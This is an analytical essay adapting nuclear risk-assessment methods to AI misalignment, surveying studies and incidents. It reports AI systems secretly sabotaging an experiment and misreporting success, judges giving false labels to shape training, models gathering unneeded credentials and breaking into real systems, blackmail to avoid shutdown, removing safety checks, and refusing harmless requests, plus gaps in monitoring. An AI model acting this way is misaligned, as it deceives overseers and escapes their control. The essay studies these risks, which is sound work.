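The same formula applies to minor harms, but with many more people and a higher risk per reply. A 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction is hard for one person to notice. But Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. If the effect held for all of them, it would affect tens of millions of people.

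The formula assumes that every reply adds the same risk. That may be wrong for delusions, where a thousand replies to one person over a month could be far worse than one reply each to a thousand people. An analyst could divide users into groups by how heavily they use the model and how vulnerable they are, then add up the results:

> H = Σ U(g) × E(g) × ΔR(g), summed over every group g

The total should grow steadily as more people use the model. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026. If the share showing signs of psychosis or mania stayed at 0.07 percent, that would be 630,000 people. The total could also jump suddenly, because one update can change the risk for everyone at once. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. At that rate, a fault like the one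 in GPT-4o could affect up to 7.7 billion messages in three days.

### Bad advice to people with power

Sycophancy could also do harm through people whose decisions affect many others. Suppose a minister or a chief executive asks a model to check a plan, and it mostly supplies reasons in favor. Only one person has received bad advice, but the loss could be enormous. An analyst would learn little about it by adding up risks per user. The estimate would depend on how much the advice changed the decision, whether anyone else reviewed it, and how much harm a mistake would do.

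There is little direct evidence on how sycophancy affects the judgment of people in power. The experiments on judgment recruited members of the public and gave them small or hypothetical decisions. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), sycophantic chatbots misled novices on problem-solving tasks, and most participants could not tell which chatbot was more sycophantic. One participant with a mistaken theory about a task rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted them. People in power may likewise stop consulting a model that corrects them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which could be a problem if officials turn to AI for a neutral opinion.

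Other results are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann found that typical sycophantic advice moderated people's choices, although 82.3 percent of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push people further toward their initial leanings. They also cite a study of four polarizing political issues in which standard models did not shift attitudes.

A model that reinforces each user's leaning will push different users in different directions, so some of the resulting errors may cancel out across a large population. They are less likely to cancel out within a cabinet or company board whose members already agree.

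### Whether it belongs in a model of catastrophe

Some people would leave sycophancy out of a catastrophe model. The typical harm is a slightly worse decision or a quarrel that lasts longer than it should, and even the most serious documented cases mostly involve one person at a time. Public health agencies and consumer regulators already deal with harms of this kind. Including sycophancy might also distract from models that sabotage their developers' work.

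In the nuclear precedent, analysts dropped damage states for being too rare, but not for being too mild. They kept slow blackouts at the Surry plant in the study, even though the containment holds in the most likely outcomes, because nobody can know that a group does little harm before estimating its consequences.

But every accident on Surry's list involved core damage. The analysts did not count the many minor faults that left the core undamaged, and sycophancy might be more like one of those. Every model in *DelusionEval* showed at least some of the behaviors it tests for, so if any amount of sycophancy made a deployment count as misaligned, the frequency of misaligned deployments would be a very poor measure of danger.

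Sycophancy therefore seems worth keeping as a category only above some threshold, such as a measured rate of harmful replies in a particular use. Analysts should also separate mass personal use from advice to people with power over others. Personal use is common, and analysts could estimate its harm by adding up risks across users. Advice to powerful people is rarer and its consequences are much less certain, but it could still account for much of the risk, as Event V did at Surry. An average over both uses would give almost no information about it.

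## Sabotage and power-seeking as categories

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two involve chemical or biological weapons, one involves AI that automates research, and the fourth is sabotage by the company's own models. The list doesn't include reward hacking or sycophancy. It doesn't list power-seeking separately either, but Anthropic counts several forms of it as sabotage. Sabotage and power-seeking are worth separating because they do harm in different ways.

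### Breaking things and gathering access

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case that comes close to pure sabotage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent on a fictional safety project. After the project leader overruled its objection to the next experiment, the model secretly made the experiment have no effect and reported a successful run. It gained no access, computing power or influence, but its team believed a false result.

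Power-seeking without damage has occurred in real work at Anthropic. According to NDTV, the company's February report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 described the model aggressively acquiring authentication tokens during internal pilot use. These tokens give access to accounts or services. Acquiring them does no damage in itself, and the model may still do its task well, but it ends up able to do things that nobody intended.

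| | The model holds only the access its task needs | The model holds extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Its work is sound | Normal operation | Power-seeking: collecting spare tokens |
| It has deliberately damaged its work | Sabotage: voiding an experiment and reporting success | Both: planting a weakness in software for later use |

Sabotage does harm when people rely on the damaged work, so the loss grows until someone finds the fault and redoes whatever depended on it. Extra access gained through power-seeking does no harm until the model uses it, and staff can often end the danger by revoking it. Power-seeking therefore resembles the values in Surry's damage codes that describe what could still happen, such as whether the plant could get its electricity back. An analyst would assess sabotage by asking who relied on the work, and power-seeking by asking what the model could do next.

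Developers do not define sabotage consistently. Anthropic's February definition includes a model that inadvertently alters safety research. By August, Anthropic had excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report. The blogger thinks this is too narrow, because much of the harm in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. That is a fair objection to any category that depends on intent because, as with the deleted test, intent affects what the model does after someone fixes the error, but not the harm from the error itself.

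Harm that a model does to outsiders on its user's instructions is neither sabotage nor power-seeking. Lynch and colleagues tested this kind of harm with a fictional founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered or created company records that could hide the evidence in all 20 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. DeepSeek did what the founder asked, so it did not sabotage his work. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop. That fits the definition of sabotage, although the work it undermined was a fraud. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such cases and take no further action.

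### Scheming as an attribute

Scheming means hiding misaligned aims while pursuing them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists it as one of seven warning signs, alongside self-preserving behavior and unauthorized resource acquisition. But scheming is a way of acting, and a model can sabotage work or gather access secretly or openly. Scheming therefore makes more sense as an attribute of a damage category, like the letter for electrical power in a Surry code, than as a separate category.

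Secrecy matters because it affects how long the harm continues. If someone has a chance d of discovering a problem in any given week, discovery takes 1/d weeks on average. When an agent announces what it has done, d is close to 1. If d is 5 percent, the average wait is 20 weeks, during which people keep using the bad result or the model keeps its extra access.

In the simulated safety project, the team learned the truth only because the project leader asked pointed questions before release. Gemini then admitted what it had done and said it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. Without those questions, the team would have released a model that it wrongly believed the experiment had changed.

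### From blackmail in 2025 to sabotage in 2026

In its first agentic misalignment experiments, published in 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional workplaces and found that some would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Blackmail to avoid a shutdown is power-seeking under the definition used here because the model is trying to keep its position. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so those results are weak evidence about current models.

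In their 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and AISI, looked for new failures by inventing deployments in which a failure would do real harm, running them with the auditing tool Petri, and reading the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they ran its scenario 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5 sort the outcomes. In the safety project scenario, they separated secret interference from interference that the model reported to the team.

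| Model | Secret sabotage, runs out of 20 | Unauthorized but open interference, runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models and counted secret sabotage in 12 of the 240 runs, 11 of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open interference was much more common. Many models stopped the experiment without permission, evidently because they classed it as objectionable, but nearly all of them told the team.

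A score of zero in 20 runs does not rule out occasional sabotage. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of showing none. If the ten models that showed no secret sabotage share the same underlying rate, their 200 clean runs make a rate above about 1.5 percent unlikely, at least in this scenario.

Lynch and colleagues also studied AI judges, which developers use to grade other models and to build training data. The judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always no. The experimenters varied only the information the judges had about what would happen to their labels.

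When the prompt said that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were identical, so the expected effect on training must explain most of the difference.

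Stricter instructions and an explicit option to decline each reduced false labeling. Even with that option, Sonnet 4.6 gave the false label 26.7 percent of the time. Under the original instructions, judges from other companies mislabeled between 1.1 and 14.4 percent of the transcripts. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

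False labels are sabotage because they corrupt data the judge is responsible for. They could also count as power-seeking, because the judge is trying to influence how developers train later models, which isn't part of its job. In some of its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the labels as affecting its own future versions.

### Break-ins on the real internet

Power-seeking has better evidence outside simulations. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were taking cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet.

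AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions against real targets. In the worst case, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project to solve the test and used fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

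These agents were trying to pass a test, as those in the Hugging Face incident apparently were. The cases look like reward hacking if classified by motive, but more like power-seeking if classified by what the agents could do next, which is the better basis for a damage category. None of the cases shows a model seeking access for its own sake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Mythos Preview, similarly says the company had seen misaligned actions in the service of difficult tasks, but no dangerous and coherent goals.

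The incidents also suggest how long a problem can last without any scheming. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. According to thezvi, Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. If that count is right, about one in 47,000 of those runs led to a break-in that Anthropic reported, which is too few to find by reading a sample.

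### Ordinary use

Nobody appears to have documented a deployed model secretly sabotaging real safety research, and no AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and said that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident in its conclusion.

Lynch and colleagues mention one well-publicized case from ordinary use that points the other way. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Pressuring someone who has refused access to a project is a small example of power-seeking.

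The lack of reported incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people were looking closely. In February, an automatic monitor checked at least a tenth of the prompts that most Anthropic staff gave to the company's coding agent. Anthropic did not monitor customers' use for sabotage and relied on voluntary reports. Well-disguised sabotage looks like an ordinary bug, which a customer would have no reason to report.

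Sampling can still work when sabotage takes many separate acts. If a monitor reads 10 percent of sessions and recognizes half of the sabotage in them, each act has a 5 percent chance of exposure. A single act would escape detection 95 percent of the time, but if the acts are independent, a series of 50 would escape entirely only about 8 percent of the time. Anthropic (2025) made much the same distinction in a pilot report, claiming strong reassurance against harm that required long, reliable execution without detection, and less against harm from one-off actions.

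Tests and early use may not reveal a model's worst behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's most concerning behavior emerged only after a 24-hour review, while Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had found it hard to reproduce long-running, networked work in such a short review.

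### The developers' own ratings

Anthropic has rated this risk repeatedly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in the company's October 2025 pilot report.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
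| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Current models, including the internal "Model 2" | Low |

The summary of the models' system card first gave the June rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it on June 25 to match the main text. The rating itself rose two months later. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general.

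The ratings are words without probabilities, so they don't show how much the risk rose between "very low" and "low". They also measure different things from one report to the next, because the models changed and Anthropic redefined the risk.

The August report has the closest thing to a nuclear risk equation that any developer seems to have published. As thezvi summarizes it, the risk from the pathways that Anthropic considered is a sum over types of misalignment:

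> risk = Σ P(i) × H(i) × U(i)

P(i) is the probability that misalignment of type i occurs, H(i) is the expected harm if it does, and U(i) is the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's countermeasures would fail to prevent. The three types are misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, undetected severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, and undetected severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones.

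This has the form of the PRA calculation, but its types are not damage categories. A deployment moves from "unknown" to "known" when an engineer reads the right transcript, though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The distinction helps with U, since a company can only respond to what it has noticed, but it helps little with H, because an analyst would need to know what the model does and what it has access to.

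Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly get around the company's checks. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The blogger Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but finds the evidence weak, since most of it comes from tests that a capable schemer might recognize. Thezvi also rejects the claim that countermeasures would be somewhat likely to contain widespread, undetected misalignment, because a company that had failed to notice the problem would be badly placed to contain it.

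METR agreed in its review that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Redwood Research has questioned Anthropic's April claim that its alignment tests could have caught a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood also suggests that the tests are not yet critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, the low rating could be right even if the argument for it is poor.

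### Pathways to large harm

Anthropic's February report describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Each ends in an intermediate outcome, short of mass death, that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects nearly all of the risk to pass through one of these outcomes or something similar. These outcomes are surrogate end states, although Anthropic does not use the term.

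For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the acts would be. It then rated how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of any tendency to misbehave in these ways, and how much from monitoring. The table's second column sorts the pathways into sabotage and power-seeking, a distinction Anthropic does not make.

| Pathway | Category | Misaligned acts it would take | Reassurance from lack of tendency | Reassurance from monitoring |
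|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet underperformance on safety research | Sabotage | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted damage to safety research | Sabotage | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later misaligned models to use | Both | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corruption of later models' training data | Both | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
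| Escape from the company to run independently | Power-seeking | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Long-term unauthorized operation inside the company | Power-seeking | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Damage to research at other AI developers | Sabotage | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distortion of decisions in major governments | Both | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Weak |

Monitoring gives only weak reassurance for three of the pathways. For two of those, Anthropic relies mainly on the belief that its model is not disposed to do such things. For the third, unauthorized operation inside the company, that belief gives only moderate reassurance, and no other factor gives more than weak reassurance. The main protection against it is its difficulty, which will decrease as models improve.

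Quiet underperformance is the hardest to detect, because each act looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic estimated in February that such underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, since people still took part in every critical stage. The company expected that protection to weaken as it automated more of its safety research.

The next table breaks down one pathway from each category and marks what each step rests on.

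| Step | Damage to safety research | Unauthorized operation inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the opportunity | Observation: Anthropic uses Claude for research, training and safeguards | Observation: some of these agents work without a human operator |
| It takes the opportunity | Simulation: secret sabotage in 12 of 240 runs of one scenario | Observation: models have collected keys and broken into systems, though apparently to finish tasks |
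| Nobody notices in time | Simulation: in one case the team found out only by asking | Observation for break-ins, which went unnoticed for up to about three months; judgement for a hidden deployment |
| The act has a lasting effect | Judgement: the developer trusts a false result and releases a more dangerous model | Judgement: the model keeps its position when people try to remove it |
| A catastrophe follows | Judgement | Judgement |

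The evidence is firmer for the early steps toward a power grab than for the early steps toward sabotage, because people have seen agents take access they should not have had. The later steps in both columns are based on judgement.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that analysts could not yet put probabilities on such pathways. Researchers have no agreed way of dividing the pathways into steps, there has never been a catastrophic case to count, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. Carlucci and colleagues also decided against fault trees and event trees, the tools that produced Surry's damage states, because those methods assume an identifiable triggering event, and people might lose control of an AI system gradually, without one.

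They found specific gaps in the countermeasures that developers describe. Public documents do not name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict a model's use, although someone may hold it privately. One monitoring system has a 30-minute delay, during which a fast agent could take many actions. Facts like these would help an analyst estimate the chance that nobody intervenes in time, which does not require guessing what the model wants.

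### Rare, and possibly dominant

Anthropic's main concern is sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. A rough calculation shows why this category might outweigh all the others. If the chance of a catastrophe is otherwise 1 percent, and it would kill a billion people, sabotage that raised the chance to 1.5 percent would add five million expected deaths. If such sabotage had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year, the expected toll would be 500 deaths per year. At 1 in 10 million, it would be one death every two years.

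All these inputs are invented, and the result is proportional to the input analysts know least about. Event V at Surry posed a milder form of this problem because analysts were mainly unsure of its frequency, whereas with sabotage they are unsure of both the frequency and the consequence.

Sabotage of safety research could also let more misaligned models into use, as cheating on safety tests can. The reactor equation has no term for this effect, because a reactor accident does not normally make the next one more likely. An analyst who assessed each category separately and added up the results would miss it.

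The main objection to giving these categories so much weight is that the test scenarios exaggerate models' tendency toward sabotage and power-seeking. Lynch and colleagues revised their scenarios until models failed. They developed the safety project scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that it cannot be used to rank models in general. Few real deployments are as extreme as this scenario, in which the agent had strong ethical objections, its manager had restricted its right to post them, and the experiment was about to start with safety checks off.

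Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model. It was only slightly more likely to commit secret sabotage in those runs (7 of 12) than in the others (4 of 8). But the researchers could not rule out that the model suspected a test in every run and was playing the role it thought the story called for.

These are good reasons not to use 11 out of 20 as a frequency, but they do not show that the true frequency is close to zero. As Lynch and colleagues acknowledge, a low score may only mean that the researchers had not found the scenario that would make that model fail. The conduct that most worried Anthropic in Mythos Preview came to light during real work, after the tests.

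Models also distinguish tests from real life less reliably than the objection requires. During one of Anthropic's incidents, according to the second letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 correctly recognized that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. A model that acts badly only when it believes nothing is at stake can still do real damage when that belief is wrong.

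## Whether the list can be exclusive and complete

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and some ended up collecting credentials for later use. An analyst could classify that deployment as reward hacking, power-seeking or both, but choosing both would count its harm twice in the risk equation. If a model did harm in a way that fit none of the four types, the equation would omit that harm.

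Reactor analysts rarely face this problem because they write their own definitions, and the values in a damage code exclude one another. For example, a plant can't both have electrical power and lack it. But in a single deployment, a model can flatter its users, cheat on its tests and collect passwords it doesn't need.

### Overlap by definition

Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Wang, Tian and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of reward hacking in their survey. They sort reward hacks by what the model exploits. It may exploit surface features that raters like, such as flattery and length, take shortcuts that skip the reasoning, exploit its grader's blind spots, or tamper with tools, logs and tests. Sycophancy fits because the user's approval serves as the check, and a flattering chatbot wins it without doing its job. Tampering overlaps with sabotage because a model that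 alters logs damages the oversight of its own work.

Analysts could settle these cases with a rule, such as counting misconduct as sycophancy when the check is a user's approval and as reward hacking when it is any other check. But no such rule helps with a model that has two separate faults, such as flattering users in conversation and deleting tests in coding work. Researchers have deliberately given models a single fault and then looked for others, to find out whether one fault tends to come with another.

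### One fault that brings others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior.

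In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in a single field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

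The OpenAI researchers then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it and who does other bad things too. If this is right, several types of misconduct can share one cause.

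Their experiments on reward hacking are the most relevant to the damage categories. A model in OpenAI's o3-mini family was trained on programming tasks with a weak grader that did not detect changes to the tests. By the end, it was cheating about 80 percent of the time. A second copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

Both copies scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, which measures malicious, illegal or unethical answers. On narrower tests, the cheating copy was more likely to answer questions confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its task. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating produced similar increases.

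This suggests that reward hacking can lead to sabotage, but the sabotage test may exaggerate the link. In its scenarios, removing a safety check directly improves the result that the model is supposed to optimize, such as speed. A model that has learned to raise its score by any means would remove the check to do so, and the apparent sabotage could be another case of reward hacking. As with the deleted test, the damage would be the same either way, but the remedy might differ.

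Training that resembles a developer's real process may have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production reinforcement learning also led to emergent misalignment. Wang, Tian and colleagues survey evidence that such shortcuts can grow into deception and efforts to game oversight, and that the resulting misbehavior can survive later safety training.

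Chen and colleagues tested how faults spread by writing ten training sets of 1,000 examples, each with one fault in one subject, such as reward hacking in tutoring, sycophancy in business advice or power-seeking in engineering. In GPT-4.1, each set increased its own fault the most but also increased others. Sets that an AI reader rated as pushing more strongly toward their most prominent fault tended to produce more faults (correlation 0.79). But in the main test, which included harmless training data, only about 22 percent of the combinations of model, training set and fault showed a clear increase.

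### Measuring the spread

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 flawed training sets. They then measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, deception and help with weapons, and left out test questions on subjects that had come up in training. If r is the rate of a misbehavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

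> Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent is a shift of 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100 percent.

One of the 13 sets consisted of sycophantic answers. Training on it produced an average shift of 0.33 across five other kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination. Training on the other sets also made models more sycophantic, by 0.127 on average, while training on good answers to the same questions had no effect. The increase included a shift of 0.248 toward agreeing with a user's politics, but only 0.005 toward giving up an answer when the user asked whether the model was sure. Even a single type can therefore contain tendencies that don't increase together.

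The average shift differed widely between models. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged.

### Replications and repairs

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original insecure-code result in GPT-4o. They also fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned both times. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study's best-known figure, about 20 percent misaligned answers, came from eight questions that its researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On the study's 48 preregistered questions, the figure was 6 percent.

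Domingues and colleagues found strong effects in much smaller models and no clear relationship with size. The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, while those fine-tuned on sycophantic data gave misaligned answers 17 percent of the time. Insecure code seems to be a weak way to make small models misaligned.

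*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples erased the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the two sets of training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's finding that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o.

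Developers can sometimes prevent misalignment by training for less time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

Other repairs may hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers three common ones, which are mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad behavior so that the model does not adopt it as a general habit. All three could make a model look aligned in ordinary tests, but the model became broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original flawed data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), these repairs did make the misbehavior less common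 even on such prompts.

Faults clearly can spread from one type to another, but how often they do depends on the model, the training data and any repairs. Analysts therefore can't apply one overlap figure from these experiments to every deployment, but they can work out how much an error in that figure would matter.

### The arithmetic of overlap

If two types of misconduct are independent, the share of deployments with both is the product of their separate shares. For example, if 30 percent of deployments reward-hack and 1 percent are prone to sabotage, 0.3 percent fall into both categories. If the two types share a cause, the overlap is the share of deployments prone to sabotage multiplied by the fraction of those that also reward-hack. If that fraction is 80 percent, the overlap is 0.8 percent of all deployments.

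Reactor analysts make the same correction for equipment. If two diesel generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 5 percent of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, they fail together about six times in 10,000.

The table applies the two assumptions to 10,000 deployments. All the rates are invented.

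| Deployments per 10,000 | If the types are independent | If 80 percent of sabotage-prone deployments also reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking only | 2,970 | 2,920 |
| Sabotage-prone only | 70 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 80 |
| Neither | 6,930 | 6,980 |

With the shared cause, 2.7 percent of deployments that reward-hack are sabotage-prone (80 of 3,000), compared with 0.3 percent of those that do not (20 of 7,000). This makes reward hacking a useful warning sign, though 97 percent of the deployments that show it are not prone to sabotage.

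Analysts count few deployments twice, but the error in the estimated harm can be large. Suppose that a deployment that only reward-hacks costs $1,000, and any sabotage-prone deployment costs $1 million. The true total in the right-hand column is about $103 million. An analyst who records the harm from all 3,000 reward-hacking deployments gets about $83 million, because 80 of them are also sabotage-prone. Adding $100 million for the 100 sabotage-prone deployments brings the total to about $183 million, 78 percent too high.

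The overlap also affects what engineers can expect from a repair. If the 80 deployments became sabotage-prone because they had learned to reward-hack, preventing reward hacking would also prevent 80 percent of the sabotage. If some third fault caused both, engineers could stop the reward hacking but leave all 100 deployments sabotage-prone, and they would no longer have reward hacking as a warning sign. The experiments that train a model to cheat support the first possibility, while OpenAI's explanation based on characters also allows the second.

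### Worst type, joint states or attributes

The simplest fix is to rank the types by severity and assign each deployment to the worst one that applies. Gorham and colleagues did much the same with Surry's summary groups. In the example, all 80 overlapping deployments would count as sabotage, so the total would be right.

Placing each deployment in the category of its worst fault requires ranking the faults, and no single ranking suits every setting. An AI adviser that flatters a minister could do more harm than a coding agent with a few passwords it doesn't need. The method also depends on detecting the worst fault, which is often the hardest to see. If auditors miss the sabotage in a deployment that also reward-hacks, they will put it in a milder category, and that category's average harm will rise without anyone knowing why.

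Analysts could instead treat every combination of faults as a separate state, which would make the states mutually exclusive. Four types give 15 combinations with at least one fault, which is manageable, but the 16 faults that Chen and colleagues measured would give 65,535. Surry's analysts also began with tens of thousands of combinations, but many of those were physically contradictory. Faults in a model seldom rule one another out, so analysts would have to rely on a cutoff for rare combinations, several of which might include sabotage.

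The remaining option is to record attributes, as Surry's codes do. A deployment could then involve both reward hacking and sabotage without causing a problem, because the code would record each separately, along with the model's reach and the checks on its work. Only the values of a single attribute, such as "never", "sometimes" and "often", need to exclude one another.

The results from Domingues and colleagues suggest that a few such attributes might be enough. They calculated how many independent dimensions their eight measures of misbehavior really contained. The calculation starts from the correlations between the eight measures. It breaks the variation into eight components and measures the size of each one, λ. The effective number of dimensions is then

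> (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective number of independent measures was 1.63. It would be 8 if the measures were all independent and 1 if they always moved together. One component, in which every kind of misbehavior rises at once, explained 77.5 percent of the variation. Deception accounted for most of the second component.

Domingues and colleagues subtracted each training set's average before that calculation, so the result mostly reflects differences between models in how easily they changed. It doesn't show that every training fault produces the same mix of misbehavior, and other results from the same study suggest otherwise. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior.

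Recording attributes is therefore the best of the three remedies for calculating harm. An analyst might record each deployment's overall level of misbehavior, a separate level of deception, and whatever else the next stage needs. Assigning each deployment to its worst type would still help in presenting the results, as it did for Surry.

### What the four types leave out

A quick way to check whether the list is complete is to compare it with longer ones. Some of the other 12 faults that Chen and colleagues list fit the four types fairly well. Resisting shutdown is power-seeking, disabling oversight is sabotage, and encouraging a user's delusions is close to sycophancy. Several others fit none of them:

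- Refusing harmless requests.
- Inventing facts.
- Presenting guesses as certain.
- Helping with dangerous requests.
- Taking risky steps without permission.

Domingues and colleagues add discrimination and abusive content. Developers intend none of this conduct, so a deployment prone to it could count as misaligned. The four types therefore omit some faults that researchers already know about. Some omissions may be reasonable, since an analyst could cover dangerous requests in a separate study of misuse. But the analyst has to make that choice deliberately, or neither study will cover the harm.

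Unknown types are a harder problem. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that PRA is a poor fit for general-purpose models working in open-ended environments because it assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. They also describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, rather than from a list of failures. Assessors ask what harm could follow from each aspect, whether through the model's competence or its incompetence. This is more systematic, but assessors could still miss an aspect.

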